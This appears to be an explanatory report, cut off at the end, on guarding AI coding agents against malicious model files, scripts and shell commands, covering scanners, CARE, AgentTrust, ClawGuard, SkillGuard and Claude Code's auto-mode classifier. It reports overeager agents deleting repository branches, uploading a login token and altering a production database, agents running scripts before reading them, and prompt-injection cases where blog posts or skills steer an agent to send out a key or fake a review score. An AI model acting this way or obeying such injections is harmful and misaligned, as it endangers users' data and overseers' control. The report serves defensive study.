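A downloaded AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced, but with some file formats, loading the model can also run code on the user's computer. Agents may need model files for ordinary work such as transcribing a recording, where an agent could download a speech model and write a short script that loads it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists a command-line tool and an MCP server for agents that use its site, which hosts about 2.1 million models.

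The script may be a single line that loads the model. Any code in the model file then runs without another tool call, so a guard has to check that file before the script starts.

### How a pickle file calls functions

Many model files use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Most of these instructions just put numbers, text and lists in place. Others import a function from the software on the user's computer and call it with values stored in the file, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains.

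Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give a harmless example of a model whose weights are in a separate file. When a program loads the model, the pickle instructions do the following:

1. Import the function `read_weights_to_tensor` from the library that made the model.
2. Call it with the name of the file that holds the weights.
3. Put the numbers it returns into the model.

Some model files name a function that Python must call to load the model's weights. An attacker can create a file that names a function for running shell commands instead, and Python will call it. The attacker's code runs as soon as a program loads the file, even if nobody uses the model.

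A program can also list the instructions in a pickle file without carrying them out, which lets a scanner inspect the file safely.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) lists the scanners that Hugging Face runs on every upload. They include the antivirus program ClamAV, a pickle scanner called PickleScan, and products from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear on the site. The collaboration covers more than 2.2 million model and dataset repositories, according to Carreira and Quintero in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

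PickleScan extracts the names of the functions a file imports and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous functions. Hugging Face shows the names beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports the largest published totals. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. These models are not necessarily malicious, because Protect AI flags any code execution, whatever its purpose. The Next Web (2026) was still quoting the number of issues in May 2026.

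JFrog's scanner also looks for code that runs during loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. In its 2026 report, JFrog counted 495 malicious models on public registries such as Hugging Face, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. The two companies' figures cover different periods and collections, but they suggest that most files flagged for running code are not attacks. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* adds that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and some malicious ones have no such mark.

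*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result.

A guard that asked the user about every "caution" label would therefore have done so for a third of the scanned files, but if it ignored the label, the scan would be of little use. The guard would also have to look up the label itself, because Hugging Face displays it on a web page that an agent downloading a model with a shell command may never open.

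### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

Some scanners pass any file that uses none of the functions or operations on a forbidden list. A restricted loader, which replaces Python's ordinary pickle module, instead stops with an error if the file needs a function that isn't on a permitted list. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, has included a restricted loader since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6.

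The model `ner-english-fast`, which finds names in English text, is harmless and has had more than a million downloads. Its file calls functions from flair, the language-processing library used to make it. ModelTracer, a scanner that watches for forbidden operations while a file loads, did not flag the file because it performed none of them. PyTorch's loader, however, rejects the file because flair's functions aren't on its permitted list.

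In this case, the forbidden list correctly lets the file through, while the permitted list wrongly blocks it. If the unfamiliar functions were harmful, the forbidden list would wrongly let the file through and the permitted list would be right to block it. Kellas and colleagues found both kinds of error when they tested the tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. ModelTracer accepted every harmless model but missed 40 malicious ones. PyTorch's loader blocked every malicious model but also 95 harmless ones.

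A forbidden list can also cause false alarms, because some functions have both harmless and harmful uses. Python's `getattr`, for instance, fetches a named part of an object. The image-recognition model YOLO11 uses it to find part of its own detection code, and Qin and colleagues report that three scanners flagged the model for this. Removing `getattr` from the lists would prevent the false alarm but would also let through files that use it to do harm.

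The table combines results from the two studies, counting a refusal to load as a block.

| Tool | Method | Study | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Forbidden operations | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 47.6% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
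| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Language model judges how functions are used | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |

Both studies, like earlier research, show that scanners can miss malicious files. The second study reuses the models from the first, so its results are not fully independent. Its error rates also exclude files that a scanner couldn't process. ModelScan couldn't process 218 of 1,051 files, so a guard that allowed files ModelScan couldn't process would load about a fifth of that collection unchecked.

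Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file because its default list of permitted functions includes only a few basic Python ones. Most models need functions from machine-learning libraries.

### PickleBall: a separate list for each kind of model

PyTorch's loader uses the same default list of allowed functions for every model. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a file this loader would refuse. Users can extend the list, but they have to work out for themselves which functions are safe. Some developers turn the loader off instead. Flair's own loading function does this, leaving users to rely on scanners.

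PickleBall tailors its restrictions to each type of model. Someone specifies the library and the type of model that the file should contain. PickleBall then reads the library's source code to find out what such a model is made of and which functions are needed to rebuild it. It produces a list of what the file may import and a much shorter list of the functions it may call, and enforces both when a program loads the file.

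Model files often contain leftover training details that the finished model doesn't need. If one of them requires an unlisted import, PickleBall inserts an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. With this method, 17 of the 18 flair models in the test loaded, compared with none under PyTorch's loader.

The test used 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 models labelled malicious. The researchers took 82 of the 84 from earlier studies of Hugging Face and made the other two themselves. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's loader. The models PickleBall loaded gave the same results as with ordinary pickle. PickleBall rejected all 84 models labelled malicious, although Qin and colleagues later found that one was harmless.

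Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall refused, 44 belonged to two versions of the YOLO image-recognition software. Many of these failed because PickleBall's list and the model file used different names for the same component. The list might contain `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, for example, while the file used `models.common.Conv`. Better handling of names could fix this without permitting any additional components.

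PickleBall's perfect rejection rate is good evidence that it stops the kinds of attack found so far, which call functions that no harmless model of that kind needs. It is weaker evidence that PickleBall would stop an attack that uses only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. PickleBall's lists of permitted imports and functions also allow more than models use in practice. For the newer YOLO version, it permitted 1,816 imports and 61 function calls, while the test files used 63 imports and 11 calls.

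Creating a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it made loading about 2% slower. Maintenance is the larger burden. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them properly, and a library needs a new list when its code changes. They suggest that library developers could publish the lists with each release.

An agent will usually know what kind of model it wants, so it could tell PickleBall which list to use. The agent may respond to a loading error by turning off the restricted loader, as flair's developers did. A guard that reads the agent's script can check for this change and ask the user before allowing it.

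### Judging how a function is used

DITTO tries to avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of list by examining what a file does with each function. It works through the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones. It then passes the steps that involve unfamiliar functions to a language model, which can recognise that YOLO11 is using `getattr` to rebuild itself.

DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in its test and raised about seven false alarms on 959 harmless ones. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious models with GPT-4.1 nano and made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In seven of the 20 false alarms across three runs, the language model described harmless behaviour correctly but still labelled the file malicious.

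An untrusted file can also contain a prompt injection that targets a language model reading its text. The researchers tested DITTO on a file that told the language model to ignore warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated injection might succeed.

### Formats that contain only data

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file has a header that lists each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads it already has the code to build the model, so the file doesn't need to call any functions.

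By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face was also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch could use the format. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many leading models already came in safetensors by default. GGUF, another data-only format, is designed for running models efficiently.

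Pickle files appear to be much less common in new repositories. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Part of the difference is because the first sample included older models. Even among the new repositories, one pickle file was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

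Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats, often because the developers kept the pickle file for older software. In these cases a guard can require the safetensors copy. Other repositories store their weights in a safe format but include a pickle file of training settings. Kellas and colleagues found such files beside adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The guard therefore has to determine which files the program will load.

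### Code beside the weights

A data-only format works if the loading program already has the code for that kind of model. New designs may need extra Python code, which developers put in the repository beside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs this code if the user's script sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

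This setting's name is easy to misunderstand. Siddiq and colleagues found developers who thought it only let the library load descriptive information about the model. An agent may also copy the setting from a model's example code without the user noticing. A guard can look for the setting in the agent's script, then check the Python files that the setting would allow to run.

Model-file scanners are little help with this code. Siddiq and colleagues tried four of the tools used on Hugging Face, including ClamAV and PickleScan, and none flagged anything in the code that would run when a model loads. General malware rules written in YARA matched 7% of the repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches only identified a 3D-graphics file format. These results don't show how much of the code is malicious, because the researchers had no set of confirmed attacks to compare them with.

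In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that users who followed the fake model's instructions ran a script that downloaded password-stealing malware on Windows. Storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented this, because the malicious code was in the script.

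The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes both figures were almost certainly inflated, and nearly all the likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated. A guard that treated popularity as evidence of safety would have counted these figures in the repository's favor. It could have stopped the attack by comparing the publisher's name with OpenAI's or by examining the script before the agent ran it.

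## Checking shell commands and scripts: the CARE verifier

The malware in the fake Privacy Filter repository arrived through a script, and an agent can start a script with one short command. A guard on shell commands checks the command's text just before the shell runs it, but that text may reveal very little about what the script does.

### Why a command's text can mislead

All the commands in this table are harmless, but each leaves something out:

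| Command | What it does | What the text doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test && npm run build` | Runs the project's tests, then builds the project if they pass | What the project's settings define as "test" and "build" |
| `ls $FOLDER` | Lists the contents of a folder | Which folder the variable refers to |
| `wc -l *.txt` | Counts the lines in every text file | Which files match |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Starts another program and stops it after 30 seconds | What that program will do |
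| `python report.py` | Runs a Python file | Everything in the file |

Agent programs deal with part of this problem by splitting commands into parts. When `&&` joins two commands, Claude Code checks each one, so permission to run tests doesn't cover the command that follows. It also ignores a fixed set of wrappers, such as `timeout`, and checks the program they start. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a chain of commands only if it consists of plain words. If the chain contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex treats the whole text as one command, so a rule that allows one of the programs in it no longer matches.

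These rules have limits even when the splitting works. Anthropic warns that a rule against a program covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The checker and the shell may also parse the same text differently. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that all of them check a command with their own parser, then pass the original text to the shell, which parses it again. Its proposed fix, ShellPlan, parses the command once into a list of programs and arguments, checks that list and runs exactly what it checked. Comparing an installer's hash before running it follows the same principle.

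People misread shell commands too. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) cites a script from the game platform Steam that wiped hard drives because someone had misunderstood how the shell expands text. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) describes an automatic analyser for Bash, the most common Linux shell, that found real bugs but can't guarantee to find them all, because so much in a shell script depends on what happens while it runs.

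### How CARE reaches a verdict

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a guard that checks single shell commands with fixed rules and consults a language model only about uncertain ones. The guard receives the command and enough information to work out file paths, such as the location of the project folder. It doesn't receive the user's request, the conversation or the contents of any script.

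CARE first puts the command into a standard form. It removes wrappers, tidies quotation marks and decodes simple encodings without running anything. It also keeps the original text, so its rules can match either version.

A parser then turns the command into a tree that separates programs from their arguments and targets. From this, CARE computes four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Program:** CARE looks up the program in a list of about 250. Listing files scores 0, copying them 0.15 and downloading 0.40. Certain options raise the score.
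- **Target:** Writing inside the project folder scores 0. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10, but writing to it scores 0.70. A file of login credentials scores at least 0.85 either way.
- **Pattern:** CARE compares the command with 139 rules for known kinds of attack. It gives rules from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, more weight than rules the researchers wrote themselves.
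- **Structure:** An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores 0.05. Passing the output to a program that will run it as code scores 1.

The overall risk score is a weighted sum:

*risk = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × target + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure*

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as uncertain. In one of the researchers' examples, a developer copies a finished website to a server with `rsync`. The program scores 0.40, the pattern for transfers between computers scores 0.75, and the other scores are 0. The weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial.

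Like GuardDog, CARE adds up different kinds of evidence, but its weights limit each kind to at most 0.30. Even the most destructive program would therefore be only "uncertain" if nothing else about the command looked wrong. For this reason, CARE denies an uncertain command without consulting the model if a catalogue rule matches strongly, if the program belongs to a high-risk class and scores at least 0.70, or if the command writes to a protected location or touches stored credentials.

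The remaining uncertain commands go to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model for programming, along with the risk score and the rules that matched. Its instructions are to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. The model classified the `rsync` command as safe, so CARE allowed it. A version of CARE without the language model blocks every uncertain command.

### CARE's main test

The main test covered 549 commands that the researchers had not used for tuning. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from two public collections of simulated attacks. Most of the 329 harmless ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of ordinary commands with English descriptions.

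Liu and colleagues' main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a guard's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of dangerous commands that it catches:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands (75.9%) and blocked 3 harmless ones, so 98.2% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score is high, at 85.6%, even though it missed nearly a quarter of the dangerous commands.

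| Guard | Method | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 22 text patterns | 29.5% | 0% | 82.7% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer | Fixed rules | 72.6% | 0.3% | 42.7% | 0.02 ms |
| LLMJudge | Qwen3-Coder-30B judges every command | 73.1% | 11.2% | 32.7% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian | IBM's safety model | 65.6% | 45.9% | 17.7% | 17 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI's safety model | 45.2% | 1.8% | 70.0% | 460 ms |
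| CARE without language model | Fixed rules | 85.0% | 1.8% | 24.1% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | Rules, then Qwen3-Coder-30B | 85.6% | 0.9% | 24.1% | 2.32 ms |

The IBM and OpenAI models classify text in general, so a shell test puts them at a disadvantage. LLMJudge is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model as CARE. CARE consulted that model on 23 of the 549 commands, which changed three verdicts, all on harmless `rsync` transfers. That difference is not statistically significant.

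The program and target scores contributed most to CARE's F1 score. Removing the program score lowered F1 by 27 percentage points, removing the target score by 17, and removing the pattern rules by 9.5.

The threshold for allowing a command matters just as much. When the researchers lowered it from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but blocked 23.1% of the harmless ones. Someone protecting a company's live database might accept that many false alarms, but a developer running hundreds of commands a day wouldn't.

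Dangerous commands made up 40% of this test, far more than in normal use. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% were dangerous, then out of every 10,000 commands CARE would block 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would therefore be harmless.

CARE barely hindered ordinary work. On 300 tasks that asked for a shell command, an agent solved 57.3% without a guard, 57.0% with CARE and 36.7% with Granite Guardian.

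### Harder tests and the language model's mistakes

CARE did less well on commands from other sources. The researchers tested it on three other collections of attacks, paired with harmless commands, some of which looked dangerous, such as deleting temporary files. CARE's false-positive rate rose to 8–13%, and its F1 ranged from 66.3% to 88.6%. On published exploit code, the 22 simple text patterns scored 15 points higher than CARE, because the exploits tended to use the same few destructive commands.

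In another test, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to carry out harmful tasks and collected 600 of the commands it wrote. They then used a sandbox to run every command that a guard allowed. With no guard, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. CARE's static version cut this to 37.3%, but full CARE cut it only to 52.5%. These rates imply that CARE's language model allowed about 90 commands that the static rules would have blocked, and nearly all of them worked.

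The researchers suggest that the model was too lenient because it was judging commands like those it writes itself. They did not test a judge from another family on these uncertain cases, so this remains a guess. Either way, adding the model helped slightly in the main test and did much more harm in this one. The researchers recommend the static version for anyone who cares more about preventing harm than about avoiding interruptions.

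CARE covers Bash and similar shells on Linux. It checks one command at a time, so an attack spread over several commands may pass if each one looks harmless. Liu and colleagues say that CARE only partly reduces risk and that users still need a sandbox and a way to review what the agent did.

### AgentTrust: rules for several kinds of action

AgentTrust, Yang's guard from May 2026, also checks file operations, web requests and database queries. It uses nine kinds of text rewriting to produce plainer versions of a shell command, rather than parsing the command into a tree. It checks each version against 170 rules and keeps the strictest verdict, so rewriting can make the verdict stricter but never more lenient. It can also suggest a safer command, such as one that lets fewer people change a folder.

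Yang compared the rules with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model from December 2024, and with a combination of the two. In the combination, the model reviewed every action that the rules did not block, and the stricter of the two verdicts applied.

| Test | Method | Correct verdicts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios | Rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
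| 300 scenarios | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| 300 scenarios | Both | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |
| 630 scenarios | Rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.0 ms |
| 630 scenarios | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,271 ms |
| 630 scenarios | Both | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 8.6 ms |

The combination gave fewer correct verdicts than the rules alone, but it may offer better protection. In the larger test, it missed about 1 of the 344 actions it should have blocked, compared with about 22 for the rules. Most of its extra errors were needless warnings or blocks. Yang found that the model was often cautious about routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because it lacked information about the company's policies.

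The reported accuracy of the rules themselves is probably too high. Yang wrote the 300 scenarios, labelled them and used them to develop the rules. Accuracy on those scenarios rose from 44.3% with an early version's 22 rules to 94.0% with 68. Yang wrote the 630 scenarios later, but then added rules for attacks that AgentTrust had missed and retested it on the same scenarios. Yang acknowledges that this is not a test on unseen cases. The paper gives two accuracy figures for the rules on this set, 96.7% and 95.4%.

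The tests also do not show how well AgentTrust recognises an attack spread over several steps. The test program cleared the history between scenarios, so turning off that feature did not change the results.

### ClawGuard: limits drawn from the user's task

CARE and AgentTrust apply the same rules to every task. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposes writing new rules for each task before the agent reads anything an attacker might control.

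When the user gives the agent a task, ClawGuard has the agent's language model list the web domains, file paths and commands that the task should need. The user can correct the list before it takes effect. Fixed rules, such as a ban on reading login keys, apply whatever the list contains. ClawGuard blocks any tool call that matches a forbidden entry, allows any that matches only permitted entries and asks the user about the rest.

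Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three blog posts. The list permits the blog's address, the user's reports folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. It forbids shell commands, which the task doesn't need. The third post contains a prompt injection, and the agent tries to use a shell command to send the user's login key to a stranger. ClawGuard blocks the call both because it uses the shell and because it reads the key. The agent then saves the summary as planned.

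This approach can stop a command that would look normal in another task, and it needs no record of the attack. Like any comparison with the user's request, it works best when the task is narrow.

The researchers tested ClawGuard in OpenClaw with five language models. The table shows the average share of attacks that failed in the three hardest tests:

| Test | Where the attacker's instructions were | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
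|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skills | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | MCP tools | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools | 75.9% | 94.2% |

Three other tests put the instructions in web pages and documents. The models resisted at least 92.8% of those attacks without help, so there was little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues say that ClawGuard scored 100% on all three, but their results show that a few attacks succeeded against two of the models.

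Many of the remaining attacks did not need a suspicious tool call. In one, a skill for reviewing websites contained instructions to skip the review and give a high score if the site promoted green energy. The agent used only permitted tools, but its answer was wrong.

In the security tests, ClawGuard automatically refused every call that it would normally have asked the user about. Under that policy, agents kept 87.4% of their usual success rate on harmless tasks. They kept 95.1% when the researchers allowed up to three approvals per task. The security results should be read alongside the 87.4% figure, because they don't show what happens when a hurried user approves an attack.

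### Comparing the results

The three guards' headline numbers can't be compared:

| Guard | What the test measures | Harm that the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Whether it blocks single shell commands that other people or a model wrote | Attacks that need several commands |
| AgentTrust | Whether its verdict on a single action matches Yang's label | Attacks that need several actions |
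| ClawGuard | Whether an attack on a working agent succeeds | A user's mistaken approvals |

ClawGuard's results also depend on the agent's model. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 97.6% of the SkillInject attacks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 resisted 25.0%. A model's own resistance could not raise CARE's or AgentTrust's scores, because their tests counted every dangerous command or action the guard allowed as a miss.

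In their comparison, Liu and colleagues included ClawGuardSim, their rough imitation of ClawGuard's fixed rules, and it caught only 24.6% of the dangerous commands. The test commands came without a user's task, so ClawGuardSim could not derive permitted domains or files from one. Its low score is therefore not evidence against the real ClawGuard.

Comparisons within each study are more useful, especially between fixed rules and language models. In both the CARE and AgentTrust studies, the rules were more than a hundred times faster than a model that judged everything, and they caused fewer false alarms. AgentTrust's rules missed more dangerous actions than DeepSeek-V3 did, but CARE's rules missed fewer than Qwen3-Coder-30B. Stronger current models would probably make fewer mistakes than either of these models.

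Speed alone isn't a strong reason to avoid a language model. An extra second is tolerable before a risky command that takes a minute to run, but the delay adds up when an agent lists a folder fifty times. So does the cost, particularly if the guard sends the model the whole conversation each time. AgentTrust can instead send just what has changed since the last check. In a simulation of long sessions, Yang estimated that this would cut the text sent by 87%.

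Rules such as Sage's are also predictable and easy to look up, so it makes sense to use rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest, as CARE does. But CARE's results on the 600 model-written commands show that such a model needs its own test on the uncertain cases. When these make up only 4% of the commands, a guard can handle them badly and still get a good overall score. None of these guards can tell from a command's text alone whether the user authorised it, which is why Claude Code's auto mode also considers the conversation.

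### Opening the script

A guard that reads only the command `python report.py` cannot tell whether the script draws a chart or deletes the user's photographs. It can identify Python, the file's name and its location, and check whether the file exists and when it last changed. If it keeps a history, it may also find that the agent downloaded the file a minute earlier.

CARE's published scores assign 0.60 to a class of programs that run other code, which includes Bash. If nothing else about `bash setup.sh` raised the risk, its total would be 0.18, which counts as uncertain, so the static version would block the command even if the script were harmless. Full CARE would send the command to the language model, which wouldn't have read the script either.

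In *SkillGuard* (2026), after the ordinary rules allow a shell command, a small read-only agent examines the command and any scripts in the project that it refers to. This agent works out what they need to do, such as changing files or contacting a website, and SkillGuard compares this with what the user has permitted. In one example, a malicious skill tells the user's agent to run `file_backup.py`, which uploads the user's document to an attacker's server. The filename suggests a backup, so the checking agent can find the upload only by reading the script.

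The guard has to finish reading before the script starts. *APEX-Harm* (2026) found that agents sometimes run files before they have finished inspecting them. In one test, Claude Opus 5 requested both to run a compiled Python file and to examine its code in the same message, so its warning came after the file had run. In another, a Sonnet model ran a script at message 9, read it at message 24 and warned the user at message 28. A third model, Astra, tried to read a compiled program as text, got an error and ran the program anyway. A guard can prevent all three mistakes by holding the command until the inspection succeeds. SkillGuard blocks the command if its analysis fails.

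One of AgentTrust's suggested fixes has the same weakness. When an agent tries to download a script and run it immediately, AgentTrust suggests saving the script, displaying it and then running it. But it combines these steps in a single chained command, so the script starts as soon as the shell has displayed it. The agent would have to run the last step as a separate command to give anyone time to object.

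Reading the script creates more work for the guard. A Python file needs different analysis from a shell command, and it may import other files that the guard must also read. The guard also has to make sure that nobody changes the script before it runs, for example by comparing hashes. If a language model reads the script, the script's author can try to influence the model with a prompt injection. The script's actions may also depend on input it receives while running, such as a web page or a user's answer.

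A sandbox can still limit what such a script reaches. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's rules against reading a file cover its own file tools and some familiar shell commands, but not a Python script that opens the file directly. The operating system can enforce the same restriction on every program in the sandbox, including scripts that the guard misclassified.

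## Claude Code's auto mode: a model that judges each action

In auto mode, Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second language model that reads what the user has asked for and decides whether each action stays within that request. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November new interactive sessions started in auto mode by default, and the classifier was usually Claude Sonnet 5.

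Anthropic built auto mode more in response to accidents than to attacks. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, agents at the company had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computer cluster and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve.

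### Approval fatigue

In Claude Code's older default mode, the user has to approve most commands and file edits. Users approved 93% of these prompts in March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% for August. Anthropic attributes the high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

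Many users had stopped some or all of the permission prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had similarly allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent do almost anything.

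### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Reading and searching.** These actions can't change anything, so they run at once, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. **Editing files in the project.** These edits also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. **Everything else.** The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

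While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command. These rules would let the commands that can do the most damage run without the classifier checking them.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only a quick decision on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the decision is to block, the classifier processes the same material again and generates reasoning before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the actions it flags need the slower second stage.

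After a block, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. Claude Code normally brings back the permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the classifier doesn't return a usable verdict, auto mode fails closed, meaning Claude Code denies the action. When a hook crashes, however, Claude Code usually lets the call go ahead.

### What the classifier sees

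The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the project's CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes the results because they can contain prompt injections. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive that instruction. It can still detect that the agent is trying to send the file and that the user didn't ask for this in any message.

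Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it was given the explanations and results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out the results also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a few facts in a controlled way. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the classifier whether there is any such work.

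A separate probe scans web pages, files and command output before they reach Claude. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe still lets the text through but adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request. To succeed, an injection has to mislead Claude, either undetected by the probe or despite its warning, and the classifier has to accept the resulting action without having seen the injection.

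### Code from outside sources

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from downloading code and running it. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the March wording of this rule, which covers one-line installers, pickle files and similar formats. It also covers programs in a repository that the agent copied from the internet earlier in the session. The agent may run code from the repository in which the session started.

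The rule is about where code comes from because the classifier often has no other evidence. If Claude writes a script, the classifier can read it in the tool call. If Claude opens a downloaded script, the text appears only in the tool result, and Claude Code removes tool results before the classifier sees them. SkillGuard, by contrast, opens the script.

The March rules allowed the agent to install packages that the project already listed, as long as it had not changed the list during the session. The permission did not cover package names the agent chose itself, which makes invented and look-alike names less dangerous. Willison objects that this exception gives no protection when someone compromises a listed package and the project doesn't specify an exact version. Someone had compromised the Python library LiteLLM on the morning auto mode came out. The TanStack releases would also have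 qualified for the exception in any project that listed them. A waiting period in the package manager protects against compromised releases better than the classifier can.

### What counts as the user's permission

A user can override many of the default blocks. Anthropic divides the rules into hard denials, which nothing in the conversation can override, and soft denials, which a listed exception or an explicit request can override. Hard denials include sending private data to an outside destination. Soft denials include downloading and running code, and force pushing, which overwrites a repository's shared history.

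A user's request authorises an action only if it describes that action specifically. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" is too vague, and "you can force-push" doesn't name the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it should continue to apply.

Users can also forbid actions by writing, for example, "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code compresses a long conversation and drops the message. OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction about her email this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

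In *Ajar* (2026), researchers made Claude propose particular tool calls by putting instructions in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, and auto mode denied some of the calls. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This fits the design, since the user had now asked for the action, but it means auto mode gives little protection against a user's own bad request.

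### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

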